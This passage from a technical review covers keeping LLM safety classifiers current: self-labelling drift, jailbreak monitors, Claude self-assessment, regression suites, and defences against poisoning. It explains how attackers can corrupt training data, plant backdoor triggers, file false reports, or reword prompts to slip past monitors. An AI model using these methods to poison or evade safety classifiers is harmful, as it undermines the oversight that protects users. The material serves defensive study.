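The detector that started from one week did worse when it was retrained less often. With monthly retraining, its detection rate at the same false positive rate fell to 95.6%, almost no better than with no retraining. At a false positive rate of 1%, weekly self-labelling caught 97.5%, slightly less than the frozen detector's 98.0%. With human labels, the detector stayed above 99.5% on all these schedules, so the failures came from bad labels rather than from attacks too hard to learn. The researchers repeated only the main comparison, ten times, so differences of half a percentage point elsewhere could be due to chance.

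They also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, no better than the frozen detector. A classifier's own labels are most likely to be wrong on the examples it is least sure about, although those examples are often the most useful for training. If 2% of all labels are wrong and every error is in the uncertain half, discarding the other half raises the share of wrong labels in the training data to 4%.

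Detectors that need less compute benefited less from their own labels. A model about a third of the size caught 93.5% without retraining, 94.6% with self-labels and 99.7% with human labels. For another detector, which trained only a final layer, human labels raised the detection rate from 96.4% to 99.9%, but self-labels lowered it to 95.6%. An operator can't assume that self-labelling will work for a small classifier just because the classifier learns well from correct labels.

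Piet and colleagues attribute the main result to slow drift. They assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. They include only human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message and work for many questions. Their data may make drift look slower than it is. The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat use only 76 different texts, and a popular text can reappear for months with different questions attached. Once the detector recognizes such a text, it can easily label later copies correctly. Attackers who rewrite their prompts after every block would be a much harder test.

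### A monitor for novel attacks

Piet and colleagues expected self-labelling to fail if a completely new technique appeared. For such cases they built the monitor described earlier, which tests whether suspected jailbreak wording makes a language model answer other harmful questions. It starts from conversations in which an OpenAI moderation classifier flags the answer as harmful. They decided against using their own detector for this step because the monitor would then miss every attack that the detector missed.

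The monitor then tries the wording with ten new questions, each about a different type of harm, and classifies it as a jailbreak if five or more types appear in the answers. It counts types rather than harmful answers because some long prompts make the model keep answering the old question instead of the new one. All ten answers may then be harmful but contain only one type of harm.

The researchers tested the monitor on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated jailbreak methods that don't appear in their data. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks. The self-labelled detector caught 14% and 10%, so in another round of self-labelling it would have added most of these attacks to its training data as harmless.

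The monitor caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that produced harmful answers but only 81.5% of all attempts, because it ignores attempts that fail. When it relabeled everything that the detector had passed, detection rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. In a service with a million harmless requests and 1,000 attacks, those changes would mean correctly labeling one more attack and mislabeling 1,000 more harmless requests.

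### Letting the deployed classifier choose the training data

Sangfor uses the deployed classifier to select training data for the next version, but not to label that data. If the classifier classifies a harmful example as harmless, the system records the mistake and keeps the example with its correct label.

The selection can still produce a lopsided training set, because the classifier tends to err in one direction on a new threat. Before it was updated for gambling and role play, it let most gambling requests through but flagged most harmless role plays. If the system kept only hard examples, meaning those the classifier misjudges or is unsure about, the gambling set would be mostly harmful and the role-play set mostly harmless. The new version could then overcorrect.

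Ming and colleagues therefore keep all the hard examples and add some easy ones. They add at most half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label that the classifier handles well, and at most a quarter as many for the other label. They compared this with three alternatives. "Reversed" means that the label the classifier handles badly gets the larger share of easy examples.

| Threat | Examples kept | Number | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | F1 |
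|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3 |
| Gambling | Hard only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1 |
| Gambling | Hard and easy, reversed | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0 |
| Gambling | Hard and easy, Sangfor's rule | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 |
| Role play | All | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 98.5 |
| Role play | Hard only | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.4 |
| Role play | Hard and easy, reversed | 2,368 | 95.3% | 1.4% | 97.3 |
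| Role play | Hard and easy, Sangfor's rule | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.4 |

Some of the 8 to 9 points of F1 lost by keeping only hard examples may be due to overcorrection. The previous role-play classifier caught 97.4% of harmful prompts, and the version trained only on hard examples caught 89.4%. But for both threats, this training produced more missed harmful prompts and more false alarms than Sangfor's rule did, which a lopsided training set alone wouldn't explain. The new version may also have had too few ordinary examples to learn the basic difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

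The evidence that the direction matters comes mostly from gambling, where reversing the rule lowered the score by 4.6 points, compared with only 1.2 on role play. Training on the whole batch worked about as well as Sangfor's rule, so the rule's clearest benefit is a smaller training set. Piet and colleagues also got worse results from keeping only uncertain examples, but some of their labels were probably wrong. Sangfor's experiment suggests that keeping only uncertain examples can do damage even when the labels are right.

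### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic has a second source of labels that doesn't depend on what its classifiers flag. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what type of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

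On Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so misuse that neither flags doesn't count as a miss. If the false positive rate is also measured against that classifier, misuse that only self-assessment flags counts as a false alarm, even though catching such cases is one of the main reasons to have a second signal.

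Anthropic's findings with the system are better evidence of its value. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, one investigation found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Reviewers might never have looked at these conversations if they had seen only what the older classifiers flagged.

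The article also describes an experiment in which Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the self-assessment training data. Claude still detected these kinds of misuse almost as well. This ability is useful for correcting a narrower classifier, which may miss a whole category absent from its training data, as Sangfor's did with gambling. However, it depends strongly on the model. The detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest.

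When self-assessment blocked messages live, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which messages were blocked and reword them. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where attackers can't see what it flags, and groups the flags by organization every day for its safety team.

### What independence between signals buys

A second signal is useful to the extent that it catches what the classifier misses. The share of attacks that get past both is

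P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(second signal misses, given that the classifier missed).

A second signal that catches 80% of attacks overall can be too weak to stop the loop if it tends to miss the same attacks as the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 2% of attacks and the second signal misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 0.4% of attacks get past both. But if the second signal misses 80% of the attacks that the classifier misses, perhaps because both learned from similar data, 1.6% get past both. In the earlier example with g at 1.5, the second signal would then correct only a fifth of the classifier's misses, and the miss rate would grow from 2% to 2.4% and then 2.9%.

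To find out whether the second signal shares the classifier's blind spots, the operator has to test it on known misses, ideally ones that neither system found, such as bug-bounty reports. In a similar test, Piet and colleagues found that their monitor caught 95.9% of all jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, but only 75% of those the detector had missed. Shared blind spots would produce such a gap, but the detector missed so few jailbreaks that the 75% could be three out of four.

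Signals based on different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. The monitor tests what a jailbreak does, while the detector only reads the prompt. Using a different model or different training data can also help, although a stronger model may pass on its mistakes to a weaker one it trains. Anthropic's self-assessment has this limitation because Claude learned to make the assessments from a stronger Claude model.

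O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises another objection. A prompt that has just persuaded Claude to help may also persuade it that the conversation is acceptable, whereas a separate classifier is isolated from whatever convinced Claude. This is a serious concern because self-assessment has to catch jailbreaks that have already got past Claude's refusals. But a separate classifier often reads the same text, so it isn't fully isolated. Llama Guard 2, for example, accepted the attackers' notes that their messages were safe. O'Shei expects operators to use both self-assessment and external controls.

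Independent signals also help keep false alarms out of the training data. If two signals each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of those requests. An operator could automatically label a request as harmful when both signals flag it, and send the requests they disagree on to human reviewers. Requiring both signals to agree without any human review would leave their shared mistakes uncorrected.

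Sandoval and Topcu propose a procedure in which a drift alarm starts an audit of items on which no part of the system has trained. The system uses some of the newly labeled items for the update and holds out others to test it. It accepts the update only if recall and over-blocking stay close to their levels before the drift. If no update passes, the system collects more labels until it reaches a fixed budget, then recommends retraining the classifier itself.

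## Poisoning of the training data and defences against it

Someone can also deliberately introduce wrong labels into the training data. Safety classifiers are unusually exposed to such poisoning because operators train them on text that attackers wrote.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) poisoned the training data of SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that learns from the mail an organization receives. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and that the filter would always learn the attacker's messages as spam. The messages were full of words that also appear in legitimate mail, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. When such messages made up 1% of the training mail, about 100 in 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

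### What outsiders control on each route

Outsiders can get data into the training set by several routes. Depending on the route, they may control the text of an example, its label or the number of examples.

| Route | Text | Label | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | The user writes it | The operator or the current classifier assigns it | High, within rate limits |
| User reports and appeals | Users write it if they report their own conversations | Each report is a claim about the label | High if many accounts take part |
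| Bounty submissions | The submitter writes it | The operator tests whether the attack works | Low |
| Public attack collections | Anyone can write an entry | Often comes with the entry | High on open sites |

Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, describes an anti-spam model that learns from the headers of incoming mail. Kaspersky's existing anti-spam engine labels the examples, so a spammer can influence them but not label them directly. Self-labelling gives a chatbot's users the same kind of influence over a safety classifier. Sangfor's search for unusual conversations passes a cluster to staff once it has 30 members. One user could supply all 30, but staff would still have to accept the cluster as a real threat.

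Reports and appeals give outsiders more control over labels. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let it through.

Attackers can also use false reports to get harmless content blocked. In 2021 Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against individual critics of the government, according to Gleicher's *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* (2021). JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes a similar operation against opposition figures in Bolivia, linked to the government and the ruling party. These networks wanted moderators to take content down, and neither source mentions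 an effect on training. But if a platform had trained a classifier on the complaints, it would have learned to block the same people's posts.

Bounty programs receive far fewer submissions, and the operator can test each one. But operators take these submissions seriously and may write many variants of each, so one submission can have more influence than thousands of ordinary messages. Public collections, such as the security forums that Sangfor's staff use, are harder to check because the operator often doesn't know who wrote an entry.

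### Blocking harmless users and letting harm through

Some attackers want the classifier to block harmless requests. If it blocks enough of them, the operator may have to withdraw it or raise its threshold, and either would let more real attacks through. Other attackers want to block only one topic or one company's name. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep rivals' bids from reaching a customer. In their experiments on a spam filter, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in a targeted legitimate message changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases, although this took 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000.

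Narrow attacks are harder to notice. If a topic accounts for one in 5,000 harmless requests, blocking every harmless request about it raises the classifier's false positive rate by only 0.02 percentage points. An operator who watches the overall rate could easily mistake that increase for noise.

The other aim is to make the classifier miss harmful requests. An attacker may want it to miss a whole attack class, or only requests that contain a particular trigger. A behavior that appears only with a trigger is called a backdoor. It is hard to find because the classifier performs normally on test prompts without the trigger.

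Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker who corrupts 1% of the training data can make a classifier updated by rapid response either block harmless topics of the attacker's choice or miss harmful requests. Before publishing, they told the organizations they thought might be affected. There seems to be no public record of anyone doing this to a deployed safety classifier, but the campaigns against Gmail show that attackers try to corrupt training data when they have something to gain.

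### Why proliferation raises the stakes

Proliferation multiplies an outsider's influence along with the genuine attacks. If the operator writes k variants of each submission and the whole training set has N examples, then r corrupted submissions make up a share

rk / N

of it. Huang and colleagues had 1,000 variants written from 300 submissions, or 3.33 each, and the training set held 6,000 examples. An attacker therefore needed only 18 submissions to reach 60 examples, or 1%. This is an upper limit, since some variants of a corrupted submission may turn out clean.

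The multiplier is largest when the operator has few examples. Suppose the operator writes V variants for an attack class from R caught examples, so that k = V/R. The corrupted share is then

(r / R) × (V / N).

*Rapid Response* used R = 1 in its main test. Each of the six attack classes supplied about 8% of the training set, so one corrupted example could have affected that entire share. An operator is most vulnerable just after a new attack appears, when hardly any other examples exist to compare a corrupted one with.

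Adding clean data may not help much against poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught them to write gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When the researchers fine-tuned a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, the number of corrupted examples again mattered much more than their share. Further training on clean data weakened a planted behavior only slowly.

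This doesn't hold for every kind of poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference in chatbots and found that the share of corrupted examples mattered. A set with 2,000 corrupted and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 corrupted and 6,000 clean. Both studies used models that generate text, so they don't show how many examples it takes to corrupt a safety classifier. But an operator can't rely on a large training set for protection.

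### Screening submissions and variants

The operator can have a language model check every submission before anyone writes variants of it. Huang and colleagues tested this on 300 clean submissions and 18 corrupted ones for each of seven versions of their attack. The check missed 10.3% of the corrupted submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It missed 24.1% for the version hardest to detect.

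At the average rate, about two of 18 corrupted submissions would get through screening, which reduces the corrupted share of the training set from 1% to about 0.1%. But an attacker who can send 175 submissions would get about 18 through and bring the share back to 1%, so screening works much better with a limit on how much each person can submit.

Most of the check's flags are wrong when few submissions are corrupted. If 10 of 1,000 are corrupted, it flags about nine of them and 38 clean ones, so an operator who discards everything flagged loses 38 genuine attacks. Removing only the suspicious part of a submission worked poorly in Huang and colleagues' test. Of the corrupted submissions that the check caught, cleaning erased 35% completely and left remnants of the planted text in 56%.

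Huang and colleagues also tried protecting the model that writes the variants by using a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, that is, to ignore instructions in the text it processes. In an attack meant to block questions about professional law, this reduced wrong blocks from 98% to 0%. However, they tested it only on this topic and only against fixed attacks. Other researchers have broken the same model with attacks that adapt to the defense, and Huang and colleagues expect automated attacks to succeed against any variant writer. They also think a specialized model would probably write worse variants than the leading general models.

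The operator can also check the variants. Sangfor's label check should catch harmless text labeled as harmful, but Ming and colleagues designed it for accidental errors and don't report testing it against deliberate ones.

All these checks work only if corrupted examples look wrong in some way. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a poisoning attack meant to extract private training data from a model, using examples that look like ordinary contributions. The researchers mixed 100 of these examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried to find them with several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations detected none of the corrupted examples, and the best had an F1 of only 0.378.

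Draganov and colleagues' poisoning survived 11 defenses that filter or change the training data, including one that paraphrased every example. Even a judge given an exact description of how the attack worked couldn't reliably stop it. Proliferation is also a kind of paraphrasing, so an operator shouldn't assume that it removes whatever was planted in the original. But in most of the experiments every training example was corrupted, which is a harsher condition than an operator would normally face. Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking where data came from, checking whole data sets for unusual patterns, and testing the trained model for signs of tampering.

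A filter that removes unusual examples can also remove rare but genuine ones. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that such a filter lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 55% to 41%. The first examples of a new attack class are also rare, so the filter could remove the examples the operator most needs.

Methods that give extra weight to difficult examples, to help the model learn rare groups, also gave extra weight to nearly all the corrupted ones. In one case this raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Sangfor's selection of training data could have a similar effect, because it keeps every example whose label differs from the deployed classifier's verdict. If an attacker gets a harmless request labeled as harmful, and the classifier correctly classifies it as harmless, the selection keeps the example as though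 the classifier were wrong. The label check has to catch the example before selection.

### Human confirmation

Sangfor's rule that staff confirm every threat also prevents an automatic alarm or a wave of reports from starting a round by itself. But a submission can be both a real attack and corrupted. When Huang and colleagues had a language model judge whether submissions were harmful, 97% of the corrupted ones passed, compared with 90% of ordinary ones. Staff therefore shouldn't only ask whether an attack is real, and it is more useful to ask what the classifier would learn from the variants.

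Reading a sample of the variants is a practical way to check for corruption. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, at most 60 of the 3,000 variants, or 2%, would be corrupted. A random sample of 150 would contain three of them on average, with about a 5% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of containing none. At 20 seconds each, 150 variants take 50 minutes to read. This works if reviewers can recognize a corrupted variant, which is likely for a harmless question labelled "harmful" but less likely for a subtle backdoor.

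The operator can also reduce how much of an outsider's text enters the training set. Sangfor's rewriting rules help because the system applies them to the company's own requests. The outsider's examples still influence the rules, but a person can read a short list of rules more easily than 4,000 generated conversations. Outsiders have more influence over a new category of harm, where the language models imitate the examples directly, so staff have more to check.

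### Limits on each source

Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large part of the training data. An operator can cap the number of examples from each user, or give each further example less weight. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes a version in which the loss for a source s is an average over its N_s examples:

ℓ_s = (1 / N_s) × (sum of the losses on the examples from source s).

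If the operator adds up the averages for each source, a source with 1,000 examples counts as much as one with ten. The drawback is that a researcher who submits 200 different jailbreaks counts no more than someone who submits one.

With proliferation, the operator has to apply the cap before writing variants or count every variant toward it. If each source may supply at most 1% of the 300 submissions in Huang and colleagues' set-up, its limit is three submissions and about ten variants, or 0.17% of the training set. An attacker would then need six accounts to reach 1% of the training set.

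A percentage cap becomes weaker as the training set grows. In a set of 600,000 examples, 0.17% is about 1,000, four times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed. A cap set as a fixed number of examples is safer. It should also account for length, because Nelson and colleagues' attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail when they made up 2% of messages.

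Attackers can get around caps by using more accounts. Bursztein observes that limits on accounts and addresses have helped create a black market in both. Looking for fake accounts doesn't solve this, since the network in Vietnam relied mainly on authentic and duplicate ones. An operator can make extra accounts more expensive by trusting only identities that are hard to replace, such as long-standing customers or researchers who have proved their identity.

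Bursztein advises against letting a user report trigger a penalty directly. The operator should first assess whether the report is genuine and combine it with other signals. In a safety classifier, an appeal would likewise send the blocked request to a reviewer instead of changing its label, and a thousand appeals about the same request would lead to one review.

### Testing a batch before accepting it

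The operator can measure an example's effect on the classifier instead of judging how the example looks. Nelson and colleagues called their version "reject on negative impact". For each new message, they drew a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50, trained the filter with and without the new message, and counted the additional errors. They repeated this five times and rejected the message if the average increase in errors was too large.

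Testing each message's effect on a validation set caught every message from the broad attacks and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, out of about 25, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more errors. But the test failed against attacks on one particular future message, because the validation set contained nothing similar enough to show the damage.

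The operator of a safety classifier could test a whole batch this way, by training one version with it and one without. At Anthropic's speed, training an additional version takes 30 to 40 minutes, so testing 300 submissions separately would take more than a week of computing. If the full batch damages the classifier, the operator can instead train on half of the submissions and their variants, see whether the damage remains, and continue with the half that causes it. This finds a single bad submission among 300 in about nine steps, or five to six hours. It can fail if several submissions do damage only in combination.

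Newer methods estimate an example's effect without retraining. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses gradients to estimate how strongly each example influences a text summarizer, then passes the most influential 20% to a second filter based on their meaning. *GradSentry* (2026) looks for backdoors in each example's gradient, which tends to be spread over more directions if the example teaches a trigger as well as the normal task. Both methods were designed for models that generate text. In a safety classifier, an example of a new attack may also have an unusually large influence, so these methods could wrongly flag it as poisoned.

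Any such test can reveal only the damage that its prompts cover. Suppose an attacker gets the classifier to block every request on a topic that makes up one in 5,000 harmless requests. A test set of 10,000 typical harmless prompts contains about two on that topic. If the classifier normally makes five false flags on this set, the total rises to seven, which could easily be chance. But a million live requests would produce about 200 additional blocks, all on one subject. Bursztein suggests running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic. Grouping the differences in their results by subject would make this attack obvious, but a backdoor would not show up until someone used it.

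Resetting the threshold is a poor remedy for poisoning. Nelson and colleagues automatically chose new thresholds for a spam filter after each training run. The filter no longer classified legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the total. A safety classifier with a raised threshold would likewise miss more attacks.

### Voting among separately trained models

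*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that works even if nobody identifies the corrupted examples. The operator divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each example belongs to only one part, so a corrupted example can change at most one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote 31 to 19 to block a request. In the worst case, each corrupted part moves one vote from the majority to the minority, which reduces the lead by two. If V₁ is the number of votes for the winning verdict and V₂ the number for the other, p corrupted parts can't change the result as long as

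V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2p + 1.

The lead here is 12, so the verdict is safe against five corrupted parts.

| Corrupted parts | Votes to block | Votes to let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 19 |
| 5 | 26 | 24 |
| 6 | 25 | 25 |

With six corrupted parts, the vote can end in a tie. If the operator blocks ties, the request is still blocked, but a 31-to-19 vote to allow it would be safe against only five corrupted parts. The guarantee holds whatever the corrupted examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect without corrupted training data. The guarantee is only that the attacker can't change the verdict, which may still be wrong.

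Proliferation can easily break this guarantee. Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part by a fixed calculation on its content, so variants of the same submission would end up in different parts. The 60 corrupted variants in Huang and colleagues' set-up would reach about 35 of the 50 parts, far more than five. The operator therefore has to keep all variants of a submission in the same part, so that five corrupted submissions reach at most five parts, although 18 submissions could still reach 18. Keeping everything from one source together is better, because a single account then affects only one part however much it sends.

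Other steps can also carry information between parts. Sangfor derives its rewriting rules from all the examples of a technique together, and the deployed classifier helps select the training data. If the operator used either step for all 50 parts, one corrupted submission could influence every model. Self-labelling has the same problem because one earlier classifier would label all the parts.

The most serious drawback for rapid response is that a few genuine examples can't change the outcome of the vote either. Suppose the models vote 31 to 19 to let a new jailbreak through, and the operator then receives five submissions that demonstrate it. Their variants go into at most five parts, so the vote can fall only to 26 to 24, which still lets the jailbreak through. The operator could add staff-confirmed examples to every part and split only unconfirmed data among the parts. The classifier could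 then learn quickly from confirmed attacks, but the guarantee would no longer protect against mistakes by staff.

Each model also learns from much less data. On the simple task of recognizing handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 pictures added to the training data. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, they could guarantee it against only nine.

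Voting also takes a lot of computation. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapted the method to language models that generate text. With 500 models on one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. More processors would restore the speed but not reduce the total computation. Training only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster but lowered its accuracy from 67% to 54%.

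Voting may help even where it guarantees nothing. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker corrupted a tenth of the training data and divided all the data among 20 models, so probably every part contained some corrupted examples. Voting still reduced the success rate of the strongest attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. A safety service could save computation by holding a vote only on requests flagged by a classifier that takes less computation to run. But if an attacker corrupted that classifier so that it missed certain requests, the models would never vote on them.

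### Speed and scrutiny

Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid-response system can't adapt quickly, perform well on new data and resist poisoning all at once. The voting example shows this conflict, because a classifier that learns from five unconfirmed submissions can also learn from five corrupted ones. But confirming submissions resolves much of the conflict, because reading a sample of the variants and training one more version for comparison take hours rather than weeks. Some of these checks could also run while the operator prepares the new classifier for production, without delaying the release.

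Ordinary drift leaves time for such checks, but a severe jailbreak may not. Even then, the operator can respond without training on unconfirmed data, for example by blocking the caught prompts and close copies of them with text patterns. Staff can read these patterns before they take effect, and the operator can remove them once a checked update is ready. An attacker has a reason to make a corrupted submission look urgent, so an emergency shouldn't be grounds for skipping confirmation.

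If corrupted data get through, training on more clean data may not repair the classifier. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites earlier research in which backdoors in language models survived later safety training. It is safer to revert to a clean version and retrain from the base model without the corrupted examples. To remove all of those examples, the operator needs a record of who sent each submission and which variants came from it. Otherwise they may delete the original submission but leave dozens of its variants in the training data.

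## Regression suites and the decision to release

Operators can catch many of these failures before release with a regression suite, a fixed collection of tests that every new version must pass. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, frozen suite that includes past failures and runs automatically whenever the model, its prompts or its documents change. For a safety classifier, past failures include every attack that once got through, so the suite grows with each update round.

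### What a suite needs

No single test set can reveal every kind of regression.

| Test set | What a worse score suggests | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Past attacks, one frozen set per class | The classifier has forgotten the class | Only to correct labels |
| Unseen variants of each class | It recognizes certain wordings but not the technique | Add new variants regularly |
| Harmless look-alikes | It blocks a whole topic or style | After complaints or a policy change |
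| Ordinary traffic | More users will get wrong blocks | Every few months |
| General benchmarks | Broad screening has got worse | Rarely |
| Fresh attacks and traffic | The older sets have leaked or gone stale | Every round |

Sangfor's tests cover much of this list. Ming and colleagues draw a test set for each new threat from production traffic, after setting aside the 30 or more examples that define the threat for the data-generating models. They also test the three jailbreak techniques on unseen variants, which they reproduced from published research. They found no public benchmark for the three new categories of harm, so those tests come only from the company's own traffic. They measure general screening with six public benchmarks in Chinese and English.

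The harmless look-alikes matter because a classifier can score well on jailbreaks by blocking anything that looks like one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whole AI systems, found that jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, although for some systems they made almost no difference or lowered the share. Developers may increasingly configure their systems to refuse prompts that resemble known jailbreaks, so future versions of the benchmark may test reactions to the form and to the underlying request separately. A classifier's suite can already do this with four sets of prompts per technique, covering harmful and harmless requests in both plain and disguised form. If a version blocks harmless requests only when they are disguised, it is reacting to the disguise.

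The ordinary traffic in a regression suite should come from the operator's own service, because refusal rates on a public dataset can differ from those in production. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%, a difference that testing on WildChat alone would have missed.

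### How suites leak and go stale

A suite shows how a classifier handles unfamiliar attacks only if the training data don't contain the same prompts or close copies. Proliferation makes copies likely, so all variants of an attack have to go into the same set, either the training data or the suite.

Test prompts can also get into the training data through the live service. If an operator sends the suite through the deployed system to check that its parts work together, the prompts end up in the traffic logs. If the next version then trains on self-labelled traffic, it trains on its own test. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI systems that learn continuously from their users, which could also learn from being evaluated. An operator can prevent the leak by marking test traffic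 and excluding it from training.

Information leaks even if nobody copies a prompt. Developers who learn that a version failed will change the next one until it passes, and some of those changes may help only on the test set. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out how large a test set has to be to allow for this. If developers see only "pass" or "fail" after each test, H tests can produce 2^H different sequences of results, and the test set has to be reliable for all of them. To measure accuracy to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it needs about

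n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

labeled examples. With ε at one percentage point and δ at 0.01%, 32 tests take about 157,000 examples. If the developers never see the results, 63,000 are enough, and a single test takes 46,000. With ε at five points, the 32 tests take only about 6,300 examples even if developers see every result. Renggli and colleagues also found shortcuts that greatly reduce these numbers for common test conditions. Their software counts how often developers have used a test set, requests a new one when the limit is reached, and lets the developers have the old one. The operator of a safety classifier could use retired attack sets as training data in the same way.

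Small test sets are harder to reuse. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied updates to medical software, where labeled cases are scarce, in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. The usual safeguard divides the permitted chance of a wrong approval among all possible tests, which makes each test very strict. Their method passes the share used for an approved version on to later tests, and accounts for the similarity between successive versions' predictions. In their experiments, it approved many more good updates while still limiting bad ones.

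A suite can become less useful over time even if it hasn't leaked. Once every version catches every prompt in a set, the set no longer helps the operator choose between versions, though it should stay in the suite because attackers can retry old jailbreaks. Ordinary requests also change over time, and a policy change can make existing labels wrong.

Testing a classifier on new attacks reveals both leakage and staleness in a frozen test set. If it catches 99% of the frozen set but only 90% of new attacks of the same class, the frozen score is a poor measure of how well it catches current attacks. The new attacks should come from testers or public sources, because the deployed version would score zero by definition on a set made up only of attacks that had got past it.

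The software that runs the tests can also change the results. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), fixing a bug in the test software for a video model changed 41 of 2,024 verdicts, although the model and the videos stayed the same. Accuracy moved by only 0.2 points because six tests improved and five got worse. An operator should therefore keep a version history of the test software and rerun the old classifier whenever that software changes.

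### Sangfor's release rule

After training a new version, Sangfor's system calculates its F1 on the new threat and the largest fall in F1 on any earlier threat, compared with the deployed version. The two numbers determine what happens next:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system writes new training examples.
- If F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points, the version is ready for release.
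- In all other cases, the version goes through the corrective stage of reinforcement learning.

Under the rule, two of the six versions that Ming and colleagues describe went to the corrective stage. The classical Chinese version scored 92.65 on its new threat before that stage and 96.65 after it. The role-play version went there only because it scored below 95 on role play. The correction also happened to reverse its losses on the four earlier threats. Those losses were within the limit, so the version could have been released with all of them if it had scored 95 on role play.

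Small losses can add up because the rule compares each version only with the one before it. The classifier's F1 on classical Chinese was 96.65 when it learned that threat in v1. Each of the five later updates could have lowered F1 by 5 points without breaking the rule. That would have left it at 71.65, slightly below the 72.68 that the classifier scored before it learned the threat. The actual loss was less than half a point, so this weakness in the rule did no harm here.

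The rule also doesn't cover the general benchmarks or the reproduced attacks. Ming and colleagues report those scores, but a version could do much worse on them and still qualify for release.

### Choosing the reference version

Statisticians call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several approval rules for medical classifiers in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update was acceptable if sensitivity (recall) or specificity (the share of negative cases correctly cleared) improved and neither fell by more than 5 points.

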